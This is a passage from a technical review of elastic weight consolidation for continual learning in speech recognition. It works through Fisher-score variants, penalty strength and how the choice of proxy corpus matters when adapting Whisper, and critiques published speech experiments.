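3. Train on the new domain with the loss above. At each step the penalty adds $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})$ to the ordinary gradient for weight $i$.
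4. Before the next domain, save new anchor weights and update the scores.

The developer can delete the old recordings after step 2. EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, or about 3.1 billion in total for the largest Whisper model. The penalty has no effect on the first training step, because no weight has moved yet, and it grows stronger as a weight moves further from its old value.

### How far each weight moves

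With a single weight, the balance between the two domains has an exact solution. Let the new loss be $\tfrac{b}{2}(\theta-\theta_B)^2$, where $b$ is its curvature and $\theta_B$ is the value that would suit the new domain best. Setting the derivative of the full loss to zero gives

$$b(\theta-\theta_B)+\lambda F(\theta-\theta_A)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\theta-\theta_A}{\theta_B-\theta_A}=\frac{b}{b+\lambda F}.$$

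The weight therefore moves a fraction $b/(b+\lambda F)$ of the way from its old value to its new optimum, or half of the way when $\lambda F=b$. For example, if $b=1$, $\lambda=100$, the old value is 0.50 and the new optimum is 0.70, an important weight with $F=0.09$ moves 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the distance and ends at 0.52. An unimportant weight with $F=0.001$ moves 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%, of the distance and ends at 0.68.

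EWC also does better in the earlier example with two weights, where plain gradient descent raised the old loss by 0.505. If we use the two curvatures, 100 and 1, as Fisher scores and set $\lambda=0.1$, the penalized loss has its minimum at about (0.002, 0.189). This point solves the new task almost perfectly and raises the old loss by only 0.018.

Only the product $\lambda F$ matters, so if a program computes Fisher scores that are ten times smaller, $\lambda$ must be ten times larger to produce the same model. Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers compute $F$ in the same way.

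### True and empirical Fisher scores

The definition of the score is

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x,\theta_A)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x,\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right]_{\theta=\theta_A}.$$

Here the outputs $y$ come from the model's own predictions, not from the reference transcripts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone and is never negative. Benzing (2020) notes in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that the match also requires the model's predicted probabilities to be right.

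Many programs instead use the correct output from the training data, which gives the empirical Fisher and needs only one gradient per example. Chaudhry and colleagues defended this shortcut by arguing that a well-trained model's predictions are close to the truth, so the two versions should behave alike. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that the conditions for this agreement are unlikely to hold in practice and that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature.

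The true and empirical Fisher can differ widely, even when the model is choosing between only two tokens. If the model gives the token in the reference transcript probability $p$, the true Fisher for the difference between the two tokens' logits (the raw outputs that the model turns into probabilities) is $p(1-p)$, and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$. At $p=0.99$ these are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the empirical version gives a well-learned example about a hundredth of the importance. If the transcript is wrong and the model gives its token a probability of only 0.01, the true value is still 0.0099 but the empirical value is 0.98. One wrong token then counts as much as almost ten thousand well-recognised ones, which is a real danger in speech corpora with imperfect transcripts.

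Two recent papers try to correct the loss of importance for well-learned examples. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace it to vanishing gradients and modify the logits before computing the importance scores. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) traces it more generally to the scale of the loss gradient at the output. It removes that scale for any differentiable loss, so the correction also applies outside classification.

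van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five ways of computing the scores on an image benchmark, with five tasks of two classes each. The accuracies below are for the best $\lambda$ in each case, averaged over 30 runs.

| How the scores were computed | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Every class, all images | 84.9 | 972 |
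| Every class, 500 images | 84.6 | 668 |
| One class drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8 | 817 |
| Correct class only (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 | 817 |
| Correct class, gradients combined over 128 images before squaring | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

van de Ven concludes that it is better to use fewer examples than a cruder formula. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the advantage of the exact method is less certain than the benefit of using EWC at all. On an easier benchmark the five methods did equally well.

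The version with combined gradients is probably the most common, because popular software libraries use it. It is fast, but it changes what the score measures. If two recordings give a weight gradients of +3 and −3, the exact version averages their squares and gets 9, while this version squares their average and gets 0. Because gradients from different examples largely cancel, this version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one.

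### Scores for whole transcripts

An image classifier with ten classes needs ten gradients per image for an exact score. A speech recogniser has too many possible transcripts per recording to average over exactly. The closest practical substitute is to sample a transcript from the model's own probabilities and square its gradient. This gives an unbiased estimate and, unlike the empirical Fisher, needs no reference transcripts, so unlabelled old recordings would be enough.

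Implementation details also matter more for sequences. In an encoder-decoder model, the gradient for a transcript is the sum of the gradients for its tokens. Squaring this sum produces products of gradients from different tokens. These products average to zero if the model generated the transcript, but not necessarily if a person wrote it. How much long utterances count also depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over tokens.

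Published descriptions often leave such choices unclear. Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, call their score an empirical Fisher, but their formula sums squared gradients of the network's outputs for every token without using the reference transcript.

There is little direct evidence on how many utterances are enough. Van de Ven's result with 500 images suggests that a modest sample can work, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 100 small batches for each Atari game. Speech probably needs a sample that covers the old domain's speakers and vocabulary. If a token never occurs in the sample, the empirical score for its output embedding will be close to zero, and EWC will barely penalize drift in that embedding. Han and colleagues found that this kind of drift causes forgetting in text models.

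### Choosing a proxy corpus

Whisper's training data are not public, so anyone applying EWC to it must estimate the scores from other recordings. Wu's Cambridge master's thesis, *Distilling and Forgetting in Large Pre-Trained Models* (2023), shows how much the choice of recordings matters. Wu adapted the smallest Whisper model to AMI, a corpus of English meetings, and computed the scores from either AMI or French audiobooks.

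| WER (%) | AMI meetings | French audiobooks | TED-LIUM (English talks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 37.2 | 5.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.6 | 59.9 | 6.5 |
| EWC, scores from AMI | 22.5 | 48.9 | 6.3 |
| EWC, scores from French | 21.8 | 38.1 | 7.3 |

With scores from AMI, EWC only slowed the fine-tuning. When Wu varied $\lambda$, the pairs of error rates on AMI and French fell almost on the same line as those from ordinary fine-tuning stopped at different times. The formula for a single weight explains why. Scores from the new domain roughly measure that domain's own curvature, so $F_i\approx c\,b_i$ for some constant $c$. Every weight then moves the same fraction of the way, $1/(1+\lambda c)$, and EWC no longer distinguishes the weights that matter for the old speech from those that don't.

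The French scores worked much better. They kept French close to its original error rate and also protected languages that were not used to compute them. German, for example, had a WER of 35.8% instead of 61.9%. The average WER over the seven non-English languages, including French, was 43.3%, compared with 57.9% after plain fine-tuning and 35.7% originally. However, other kinds of English suffered, and the WER on TED-LIUM was higher than after plain fine-tuning. The penalty probably shifted the changes to weights that matter little for French but do matter for English.

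A proxy should therefore represent the abilities the developer wants to keep, and similarity to the new domain is a disadvantage. Wu also suggests that developers of pretrained models could publish Fisher scores with the weights, which would make a proxy unnecessary.

### More than two tasks

To adapt a model to a third domain, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping it close to both earlier solutions, with a penalty around each. Huszár showed that this counts the first domain twice. Training on the second domain already included a penalty for leaving the first solution, so the second solution reflects both domains. Huszár's derivation gives a single penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the Fisher scores of all earlier domains added together.

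A small example shows the difference. Let three tasks have the losses $\tfrac12\theta^2$, $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, each with curvature 1, and let $\lambda=1$. Training on all three together gives $\theta=1$. Training in sequence with EWC gives 0 after the first task and 0.5 after the second. For the third task, Huszár's single penalty has strength 2 and centre 0.5, so

$$(\theta-2)+2(\theta-0.5)=0,\qquad \theta=1,$$

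which is the joint solution. Separate penalties around 0 and 0.5 give $(\theta-2)+\theta+(\theta-0.5)=0$, or $\theta=0.83$, too close to the first task. Huszár points out that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task can hide this bias.

The single penalty also keeps storage constant, while separate penalties need another set of anchor weights and Fisher scores for every task. The single penalty is exact only when the losses are quadratic. In a neural network, the old Fisher scores were computed at the old weights and can't be recomputed at the new ones once the old data are gone.

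Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, developed the single penalty into online EWC. After each task they update a running total

$$F^{*}_t=\gamma F^{*}_{t-1}+F_t,$$

with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and use $\gamma F^{*}_t$ as the importance in the next penalty. With $\gamma=0.95$, a task's scores fall to about 60% of their original size after ten more tasks. The model thus forgets old tasks gradually and keeps some room for new ones. Schwarz and colleagues also rescale each task's scores to the same overall size before adding them, since otherwise tasks with more confident predictions would get more protection.

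They tested both versions on a sequence of 50 handwritten alphabets. After one pass, average accuracy was 70.0% with online EWC, 67.3% with separate penalties and 26.2% with plain fine-tuning. The difference between the two versions is within the variation across task orders, but online EWC stored about 0.4 million numbers, compared with 11 million for separate penalties. In a smaller test with shuffled digit images, separate penalties preserved the first task better, as expected from Huszár's argument. Neither version solved the plasticity problem. On a new Atari game, after training on other games, both reached only about half the score of a network trained on that game alone.

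Low forgetting can also mean that a model has almost stopped learning. Ahadzi and colleagues adapted Whisper small to ten successive batches of children's speech, about 12 hours each, with a single penalty centred on the latest weights. With EWC, test WER was 21.4% after the first batch and stayed at 21.11% from the fourth to the tenth. Without EWC, it ended at 22.3%. Ahadzi and colleagues attribute the plateau to the similarity of the batches, but a model whose weights hardly moved would produce the same plateau.

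### Absolute instead of squared gradients

Squaring the gradients gives very large ones heavy influence. The absolute Fisher uses the gradient's absolute value, $\mathbb{E}\,|g_i|$, instead of its square. A recording whose gradient is 100 times larger than usual counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, rather than the 10,000 times it would with squaring.

Benzing showed that the absolute Fisher, $\mathbb{E}\,|g_i|$, is closely related to the square root of the Fisher score. If a weight's gradients are normally distributed across examples with a mean close to zero, then $\mathbb{E}\,|g_i|\approx0.8\sqrt{F_i}$. Two weights whose Fisher scores differ by a factor of 10,000 would then differ by a factor of only 100 in absolute Fisher, so the penalty would still favour the more important weight, but by much less.

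This connection also explains two rivals of EWC. Memory aware synapses measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, and synaptic intelligence adds up each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss during training. Benzing found that both approximate the square root of the Fisher score. For synaptic intelligence this is an accident, because the method measures gradients on the same small batches it trains on, and the resulting noise biases and dominates its scores. Removing this bias lowered accuracy on an image benchmark from 74.4% to 72.5%, while keeping only the bias gave 75.1%.

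Benzing knows of no theoretical reason to take the square root in this setting, and doing so made little difference. On the same benchmark, accuracy was 73.1% with ordinary Fisher scores, 73.5% with their square roots and 73.4% with the absolute Fisher. Absolute gradients might help more with speech, where some transcripts are wrong, but these image experiments do not test that.

### What the approximation misses

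The diagonal approximation treats each weight separately, although weights often compensate for each other. Suppose the old loss is $50(a+b)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are the changes to two weights. Changing them by 0.1 and −0.1 leaves this loss unchanged, but the diagonal penalty, $50(a^2+b^2)$, is 1.0, so EWC discourages a harmless change. Changing both by 0.1 raises the old loss by 2.0, but the penalty is still 1.0, half the actual increase. If the loss depended in the same way on the sum of a hundred changes, and all were equal, the penalty would be a hundredth of the increase.

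More detailed approximations exist but require more computation. Benzing lists versions that keep blocks of the Fisher matrix for each layer or use the full Hessian in small networks. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps a single dominant direction that involves all the weights, which takes little computation to obtain for image generators.

The Gaussian also approximates the old loss only locally. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested it by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played an Atari game. Noise that mostly affected weights with low Fisher scores did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the scores do reflect importance. But noise restricted to directions in which the Fisher information predicted no effect did as much damage as noise that merely favoured low-scoring weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident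 about which weights are unimportant.

### Early speech experiments

In *Reducing Geographic Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition via Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2022), Trinh, Ghahremani and colleagues used EWC to improve a voice assistant for regions where it made the most errors. They divided the users into 126 geographic regions and trained a recogniser on 10,000 hours of speech from random users. They then adapted it on another 10,000 hours from the 35 regions with the highest error rates. They used the empirical Fisher and set $\lambda$ to 1 without tuning it.

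EWC lowered the WER by 3.2% in the worst region and by 1.3% overall, relative to the original recogniser. Plain fine-tuning lowered it by 2.9% and 1.1%. Since plain fine-tuning improved overall accuracy, there was hardly any forgetting for EWC to prevent. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to a low learning rate and to original training data that already included some of the difficult regions. The experiment shows that EWC can be harmless in a mild adaptation, but it provides little evidence about severe forgetting.

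Pham, Niehues and Waibel (2022), in *Towards continually learning new languages*, set a much harder test. They built a recogniser for ten languages from pretrained components and then added 16 more. When they added all 16 at once, plain fine-tuning pushed the WER on the old languages above 100%. EWC alone reduced forgetting, but WER on the old languages was still high, and WER on the new ones fell only to 30.1%.

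EWC worked well only when combined with weight factorisation, which gives each language a small set of its own weights and uses them to adjust the large shared matrices. In this design, the error rate on the old languages started at 7.7%. Fine-tuning the shared weights without a penalty raised it to 29.8%, while EWC held it to 8.4%. The error rate on the new languages averaged 13.6% with or without the penalty.

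The protection weakened when Pham and colleagues added the languages in three steps. With EWC, the average WER on the original ten rose to 8.1%, then 9.8% and finally 11.7%, whereas freezing the shared weights kept it at 7.7%. EWC at first learned the first group of new languages better, with a WER of 11.0% compared with 13.2% for frozen weights, but it lost this advantage by the end, when its WER on that group had risen to 14.0%.

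Pham and colleagues suggest that the network ran out of unimportant weights. They counted a weight as important if its Fisher score was at least 0.25, and the share of such weights grew from about 75% after the initial training to 99% after one step. Some of this growth is built into the method, because they add up the scores over tasks and a sum of squares can't fall as terms are added. Online EWC's decay would counteract this growth, but it would also weaken protection for the first languages. Pham and colleagues also argue that the approximation works only when the new data are fairly close to the old, which is unlikely for a new language.

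### Adding Irish to Whisper

Qian, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn and Don't Forget*, tested EWC on a much larger pretrained model, Whisper large-v3. They added Irish, which Whisper does not support, using 12 hours of read speech from FLEURS, a corpus of 102 languages. They computed Fisher scores from the FLEURS training recordings in either English or Welsh and chose the best $\lambda$ from six values between 0.00001 and 1. The last three rows of the table are for English recordings from other sources.

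| WER (%) | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | EWC, English scores | EWC, Welsh scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 110.4 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Welsh | 27.5 | 96.8 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Occitan | 64.2 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| English | 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Spanish | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| LibriSpeech | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Artie | 5.6 | 13.0 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| TED-LIUM | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

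Plain fine-tuning made the model partly usable for Irish but ruined its Welsh, while English and Spanish got only slightly worse. With EWC, Irish was about three points worse than with plain fine-tuning, but most of the damage to English and Spanish was prevented. Welsh remained badly damaged. EWC prevented about a quarter of the rise in Welsh WER when its importance scores were computed on English, and about 44% when they were computed on Welsh.

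The Welsh scores protected English as well as the English scores did. That does not necessarily mean that the two languages depend on the same weights, because the best $\lambda$ was 1.0 with Welsh scores and only 0.1 with English ones. A stronger penalty holds back more weights in general. The value for Welsh was also the largest they tried, so an even stronger penalty might have preserved Welsh better, though probably with a higher error rate on Irish. (Their penalty lacks the factor of ½, so their $\lambda$ corresponds to twice that value in the formula above.)

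To see which languages were most at risk, Qian and colleagues used the Fisher overlap, a measure from the original EWC paper. They scale the Fisher scores of each language so that they add up to 1 and write them as $\hat F_1$ and $\hat F_2$. The overlap is $1-d^2$, where, for diagonal scores,

$$d^2=\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\sqrt{\hat F_{1,i}}-\sqrt{\hat F_{2,i}}\right)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-d^2=\sum_i\sqrt{\hat F_{1,i}\,\hat F_{2,i}} .$$

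The overlap is 0 if the two languages depend on entirely different weights and 1 if their scores are proportional. With two weights, scores of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give an overlap of 0.6, so quite different patterns can still produce a fairly high value.

Irish overlapped more with Welsh and Occitan than with English and Spanish. Welsh and Occitan also had the largest increases in WER after plain fine-tuning, at 69.3 and 15.6 points, compared with 2.0 for English and 1.3 for Spanish. The overlap could be a useful warning, since a developer can compute it before training from a small sample of each language.

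But four languages is a small sample, and the pattern may have another cause. Irish, Welsh and Occitan were the three languages Whisper transcribed worst before fine-tuning. If the scores were computed from reference transcripts, as the paper's term "observed Fisher" suggests, they depend heavily on the model's errors. The high overlap may then partly reflect weights involved in similar errors rather than weights that hold knowledge common to the three languages.

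## How the strength of the penalty sets the trade-off

The regularisation strength λ controls how far elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets a model move towards the new domain. Each weight moves a fraction $b/(b+\lambda F)$ of the way from its old value to its new optimum, where $b$ is the curvature of the new loss and $F$ is the weight's Fisher score. With $b=1$ and $F=0.01$, the weight moves about 91% of the way at $\lambda=10$, 50% at $\lambda=100$ and 9% at $\lambda=1000$.

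| λ | λF | Distance moved | Gain on new domain | Damage to old domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The last two columns show the gain and damage as shares of what moving the whole way would produce. If both losses are quadratic, a weight that moves a fraction $m$ of the distance gets $1-(1-m)^2$ of the gain and does $m^2$ of the damage. Moving halfway therefore produces three quarters of the gain and a quarter of the damage.

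In a real model, Fisher scores differ by orders of magnitude between weights, and λ sets a soft cut-off at $b/\lambda$. Weights with scores far above the cut-off stay near their anchors, and those far below it move almost freely. Raising λ tenfold lowers the cut-off to a tenth of its value. If most of the weights useful for the new domain then lie above the cut-off, the model stops learning.

### Learning rate and training length

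The fraction describes where a weight ends up if training reaches the balance point $\hat\theta$. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, each step changes the remaining distance by a constant factor:

$$\theta_{k+1}-\hat\theta=\bigl[1-\eta(b+\lambda F)\bigr](\theta_k-\hat\theta).$$

If $\eta(b+\lambda F)$ is greater than 2, the factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last and the weight diverges. With $\eta=0.01$, $b=1$ and $F=0.01$, this happens once λ exceeds 19,900. For a weight with $F=10$, the limit is only 19.9. The highest Fisher score therefore determines the largest safe λ, even if that λ barely restrains most weights. Lowering the learning rate to 0.00001 raises the limit for $F=10$ to about 20,000.

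Most speech experiments use Adam or a variant. Because Adam rescales the gradients, the exact limit no longer applies, and a strongly penalised weight is more likely to oscillate around its anchor than to diverge.

Very short or slow training causes the opposite problem. After $k$ steps of plain gradient descent, a weight has moved

$$\frac{b}{b+\lambda F}\Bigl(1-\bigl[1-\eta(b+\lambda F)\bigr]^k\Bigr)$$

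of the distance to its new optimum. With $\eta=0.00001$ and 1,000 steps, this is between 0.9% and 1.0% for all three values of λ in the table. The penalty has had no time to act, and the small learning rate alone keeps the model almost frozen. A comparison of λ values under such conditions would find no difference between them.

### Why published values are not comparable

The λ values in speech papers range over many orders of magnitude. Qian and colleagues chose 0.1 or 1 for adding Irish to Whisper, depending on which language's data they used to compute the Fisher scores. CL-MASR uses 5. Chauhan, Solanki and colleagues (2025) settled on 10 for Hindi telephone speech in *Navigating the Reality Gap*, and Kordt and colleagues used 1,000 for speech with hesitations. *Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities* (2019) used 1,000,000.

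Two further studies describe their penalties in detail. *A Study on Regularization-Based Continual Learning Methods for Indic ASR* (T and Nirmala, 2025) added eight Indian languages to a Hindi recogniser. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (On and Beigi, 2026) adapted Whisper small to company earnings calls. The table shows how much the meaning of λ varies.

| Study | λ | Factor in the loss | Importance scores | Weights covered |
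|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 0.1 or 1 | λ | Squared gradients | All |
| T and Nirmala | 5 or 10 | λ | Squared, summed over languages | All |
| Chauhan and colleagues | 10 | λ/2 | Absolute, averaged over segments | Low-rank adapter only |
| On and Beigi | 10,000 (encoder), 2,500 (decoder) | λ/2 | Squared gradients | Encoder and decoder separately |

The first two rows omit the factor of ½, which only changes λ by a factor of two. Using absolute instead of squared gradients can matter far more. If a weight's gradients are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, its score is 0.000001 with squared gradients and about 0.0008 with absolute ones. A λ of 10 with absolute gradients then restrains this weight as much as a λ of 8,000 with squared ones. The ratio is smaller for weights with larger gradients, so no single conversion factor works for the whole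 model.

Averaging also changes the scale of the scores. Suppose one program sums the loss over the 50 tokens of a transcript and another averages it. Averaging makes the gradients 50 times smaller and the squared scores 2,500 times smaller, but the curvature of the new loss only 50 times smaller. The second program therefore needs a λ 50 times larger to produce the same model. Averaging gradients over a batch of 128 recordings before squaring can shrink the scores by another factor of about 128 if the gradients are independent and centred on zero.

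Summing the scores over tasks makes the penalty stronger with each new task. With λ = 100 and a score of 0.01 from each task, a weight moves half of the way to the new task's optimum after one earlier task, but only 11% of the way after eight. The original EWC, as *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes it, uses a separate penalty for each earlier task, and these add up in the same way. Chauhan and colleagues avoid this growth by averaging the scores over segments.

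The stated λ may not be the full multiplier on the penalty. On and Beigi list a global scale of 10,000 for the penalty. If this scale multiplies the layer values, as their description suggests, the effective strength in the encoder is 100 million. Their alternative method, which replaces the diagonal scores with small matrices for each layer, uses a global scale of only 48.

Experiments on images confirm that the best value of λ does not carry over between experiments, even for the same method. Liu and Chang varied λ from 1,000 to 50,000 for their corrected version of EWC, on 100 classes of images split into ten tasks. Accuracy peaked between 10,000 and 20,000 and fell only gradually beyond that. When *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* tested the method on part of a sequence from the same image collection, the best of five values was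 100, the smallest tried. Van de Ven advises against copying the best λ from another paper, especially without knowing that the implementations match.

### What happens when λ varies

Chauhan and colleagues ran the most direct sweep of λ on speech, training a low-rank adapter on successive segments of Hindi telephone calls. At λ = 1,000 and above, the penalty dominated the gradients and effectively froze the adapter. At 100 the adapter learned, but its updates were too conservative, and 10 gave the best balance. They do not report error rates for the rejected values or any result for a positive λ below 10, so the optimum is less clear than the point at which learning stops.

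It also gives little evidence of how well a stronger penalty would protect general Hindi. The importance scores start at zero and then come from the telephone segments, while the test of forgetting uses read speech. Raising λ therefore holds the adapter close to what it learned from earlier calls, which may not preserve accuracy on read Hindi. At λ = 10, WER on read Hindi still rose by 4.8 points, compared with 5.8 without a penalty.

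T and Nirmala compared λ = 5 with λ = 10, using 3,000 training utterances per language. The higher value gave slightly lower word error rates over medium and long sequences of languages, but backward transfer stayed close to that of plain fine-tuning with both values. Doubling λ is too small a change for a useful test, because in the single-weight formula it never changes the distance a weight moves by more than about 17 percentage points. The result therefore doesn't show whether EWC was unsuited to these languages or the penalty was much too weak.

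Their recogniser has two output branches, one trained with CTC and one that takes earlier tokens into account. In the second branch, EWC had the lowest WER of the methods they compared but the worst backward transfer, worse even than plain fine-tuning. Both results can hold because backward transfer is measured from the WER just after each language was learned, so a model that learns a language better has more accuracy to lose.

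Longer training also shifted the balance, as going from one epoch per language to ten lowered the WER but steadily worsened backward transfer. T and Nirmala saw a clearer case of freezing with another method, which trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs. When imitation made up half of the loss, backward transfer was the best in their comparison, but WER was close to 100% because the model hardly learned anything. When imitation made up a tenth of the loss, the model learned again and still forgot much less than with plain fine-tuning.

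The 2019 phone study compared no penalty with λ = 1,000,000 when personalising a recogniser to individual speakers and unusual names. Without a penalty, training the whole model raised WER on ordinary voice searches from 7.3% to 11.4%. With the penalty, this increase was smaller, and WER on the names fell to 28.7%. Training only the recogniser's language-model component without a penalty gave 35.9% on the names. With so little speech from each user, the penalty may also have limited overfitting, so a larger λ does not always reduce accuracy on the new material.

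A penalty can still do harm when there is nothing to protect. On and Beigi trained Whisper small first on TED talks and then on one set of earnings calls. They tested it on that set and on a second set of calls from other companies and speakers, and averaged the results over five runs.

| WER (%) | Earnings calls used for training | Other earnings calls | Change on other calls |
|---|---|---|---|
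| Plain fine-tuning | 31.9 | 20.7 | −4.9 |
| EWC | 35.2 | 21.9 | −3.7 |
| EWC with matrices for each layer | 34.3 | 21.5 | −4.0 |

All three methods improved recognition of the other calls, and plain fine-tuning improved it most. The model had never trained on those calls, so the improvement is ordinary generalisation within one domain, although On and Beigi call it negative forgetting. They did not test whether the model got worse on TED talks, the speech that the Fisher scores were meant to protect. The experiment suggests that a penalty can reduce learning, here by about three points, although with five runs the difference between EWC and plain fine-tuning could be due to chance ($p=0.22$).

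### A flat curve in children's speech

Ahadzi and colleagues compared EWC with synaptic intelligence, the rival method that adds up each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss during training. To estimate this contribution, written $\omega_i$, it multiplies the weight's gradient by the change in the weight at every step, sums the products and reverses the sign. If the weight's overall change during the task is $\Delta_i$, its importance is

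$$\Omega_i=\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2+\xi},$$

where the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. These scores accumulate over tasks, and the penalty is $\alpha\sum_i\Omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i})^2$, with α in the role of λ.

Dividing by the squared movement turns the score into a measure of curvature. If a weight moves 0.2 to the minimum of a quadratic loss and lowers the loss by 0.02, its score is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, half the curvature of 1. With α = 1, the penalty then reproduces the old loss around its minimum. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), which introduced the method, $\omega_i$ can be interpreted as a weight's exact contribution when the gradients come from the full dataset and the steps are infinitely small. The method also needs the path the weights took during training. Nobody outside OpenAI has this path for Whisper's pretraining, so synaptic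 intelligence can only protect what the model learns during later adaptation.

The speakers in this study were children in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual tutor. Each of the ten batches had 56 to 67 speakers, some of them from earlier batches. Ahadzi and colleagues trained Whisper small for three epochs on each batch and kept the epoch with the lowest WER on a fixed development set. They continued training from the latest model in the main runs and from the best of the last three models in others.

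| Test WER (%) after batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.42 | 21.32 | 21.98 | 22.27 | 22.27 | 22.27 |
| EWC | 21.42 | 21.08 | 21.30 | 21.11 | 21.11 | 21.11 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 21.42 | 21.22 | 21.29 | 21.30 | 21.30 | 21.30 |
| No protection, best of last three | 21.42 | 21.32 | 21.98 | 23.24 | 27.38 | 21.18 |
| EWC, best of last three | 21.42 | 21.08 | 21.30 | 22.79 | 25.69 | 21.30 |
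| Synaptic intelligence, best of last three | 21.42 | 21.22 | 21.29 | 23.05 | 25.61 | 21.29 |

In the main runs, EWC finished with a WER 1.16 points below plain fine-tuning, a relative reduction of 5.2%. The penalty can't be what kept WER steady, because plain fine-tuning was equally steady, with a test WER of exactly 22.27% after every batch from the fourth to the tenth. Ahadzi and colleagues, however, interpret the steady WER as evidence that the two methods retained earlier knowledge while adapting to new data.

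The most likely explanation is that all three models had almost stopped learning. Ahadzi and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0000125 down to 0.0000000001, but do not report which they used for the final runs. If the optimiser was Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. At the lowest rate, three epochs on about 6,200 utterances would move a weight by at most around 0.000002, even with an update after every utterance. Choosing settings by development WER could favour such low rates if training at higher rates made recognition worse.

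Ahadzi and colleagues attribute the seven identical results in a row to the similarity of the batches. Similar batches would explain small changes, but identical results are hard to explain if the weights were still changing appreciably. The runs where the final model was chosen from the last three show that training on this corpus could still change WER by several points, and in those runs the unprotected model finished slightly ahead of both methods.

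EWC's advantage in the main runs therefore arose between the second and fourth batches. All the tests used children's speech, so they do not show whether Whisper forgot how to recognise adults' speech. Testing the model on the newest speakers before and after each batch would have shown whether it was still learning, and measuring how far its weights moved would have shown whether they were still changing.

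### Choosing λ when the old validation data are gone

A developer who has deleted all the old recordings cannot choose λ by measuring forgetting directly, but can still measure how much the penalty reduces accuracy on the new domain. One approach is to fine-tune once without a penalty, decide how much accuracy on the new domain to give up, and use the largest λ that stays within that limit. For Irish, EWC raised WER by about three points compared with fine-tuning without a penalty, which might be acceptable to someone who also needs English and Spanish. Choosing λ this way limits the loss of plasticity but does not guarantee any particular level of retention.

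Dividing the penalty by λ gives a rough estimate of how much the old loss has risen, and requires only the anchor weights and stored scores. A developer can compare this estimate across several values of λ. It is more useful for ranking runs than for predicting WER, because it ignores interactions between weights and depends on the scale of the scores. It also does not measure forgetting in old domains that the scores do not represent.

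On and Beigi instead set the strength by comparing the size of the penalty's gradient with that of the speech loss. They aimed for a ratio well below 1 so that the penalty would influence training without dominating it. This method needs no old data once the scores exist. However, the two gradients are equal and opposite at the balance point, so their average sizes match there. A ratio that stays far below 1 can therefore mean that training ended before the penalty had much effect. On and Beigi trained for only 120 steps and raised λ linearly from zero over the first 50.

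Tuning on a shorter sequence of tasks is also risky. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), which studies hand-gesture recognition from muscle signals, found that penalty values chosen with six people did not work for all 27. Some penalties were so strong that they froze the network, which made it look as if it had retained its old knowledge. The study counts a network as frozen if its accuracy on the last tasks is below 60% just after training on them. Networks that passed this check still lost 16 to 29 percentage points of accuracy through forgetting.

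For speech, such a check should include whatever is new about the domain. In Kordt and colleagues' experiment, EWC improved WER, so the adaptation would have looked successful on that measure alone, but the model barely learned the new markers for hesitations and repetitions.

### Adapting the strength to the task or layer

Mi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning for Natural Language Generation in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, change λ for each task according to vocabulary size:

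$$\lambda=\lambda_{\text{base}}\sqrt{V_{\text{old}}/V_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the number of different words in all earlier tasks and $V_{\text{new}}$ the number in the current one. With 1,000 old words and 250 new ones, λ is twice its base value. They combined this adjusted λ with replay of old examples in a system that writes replies about hotels, trains and other services. The share of missing or redundant details over all tasks learned so far was 4.8%, compared with 5.6% for a fixed λ. The base value still needed tuning, and the best was 300,000 for their main network but 30,000 for GPT-2, a pretrained language model.

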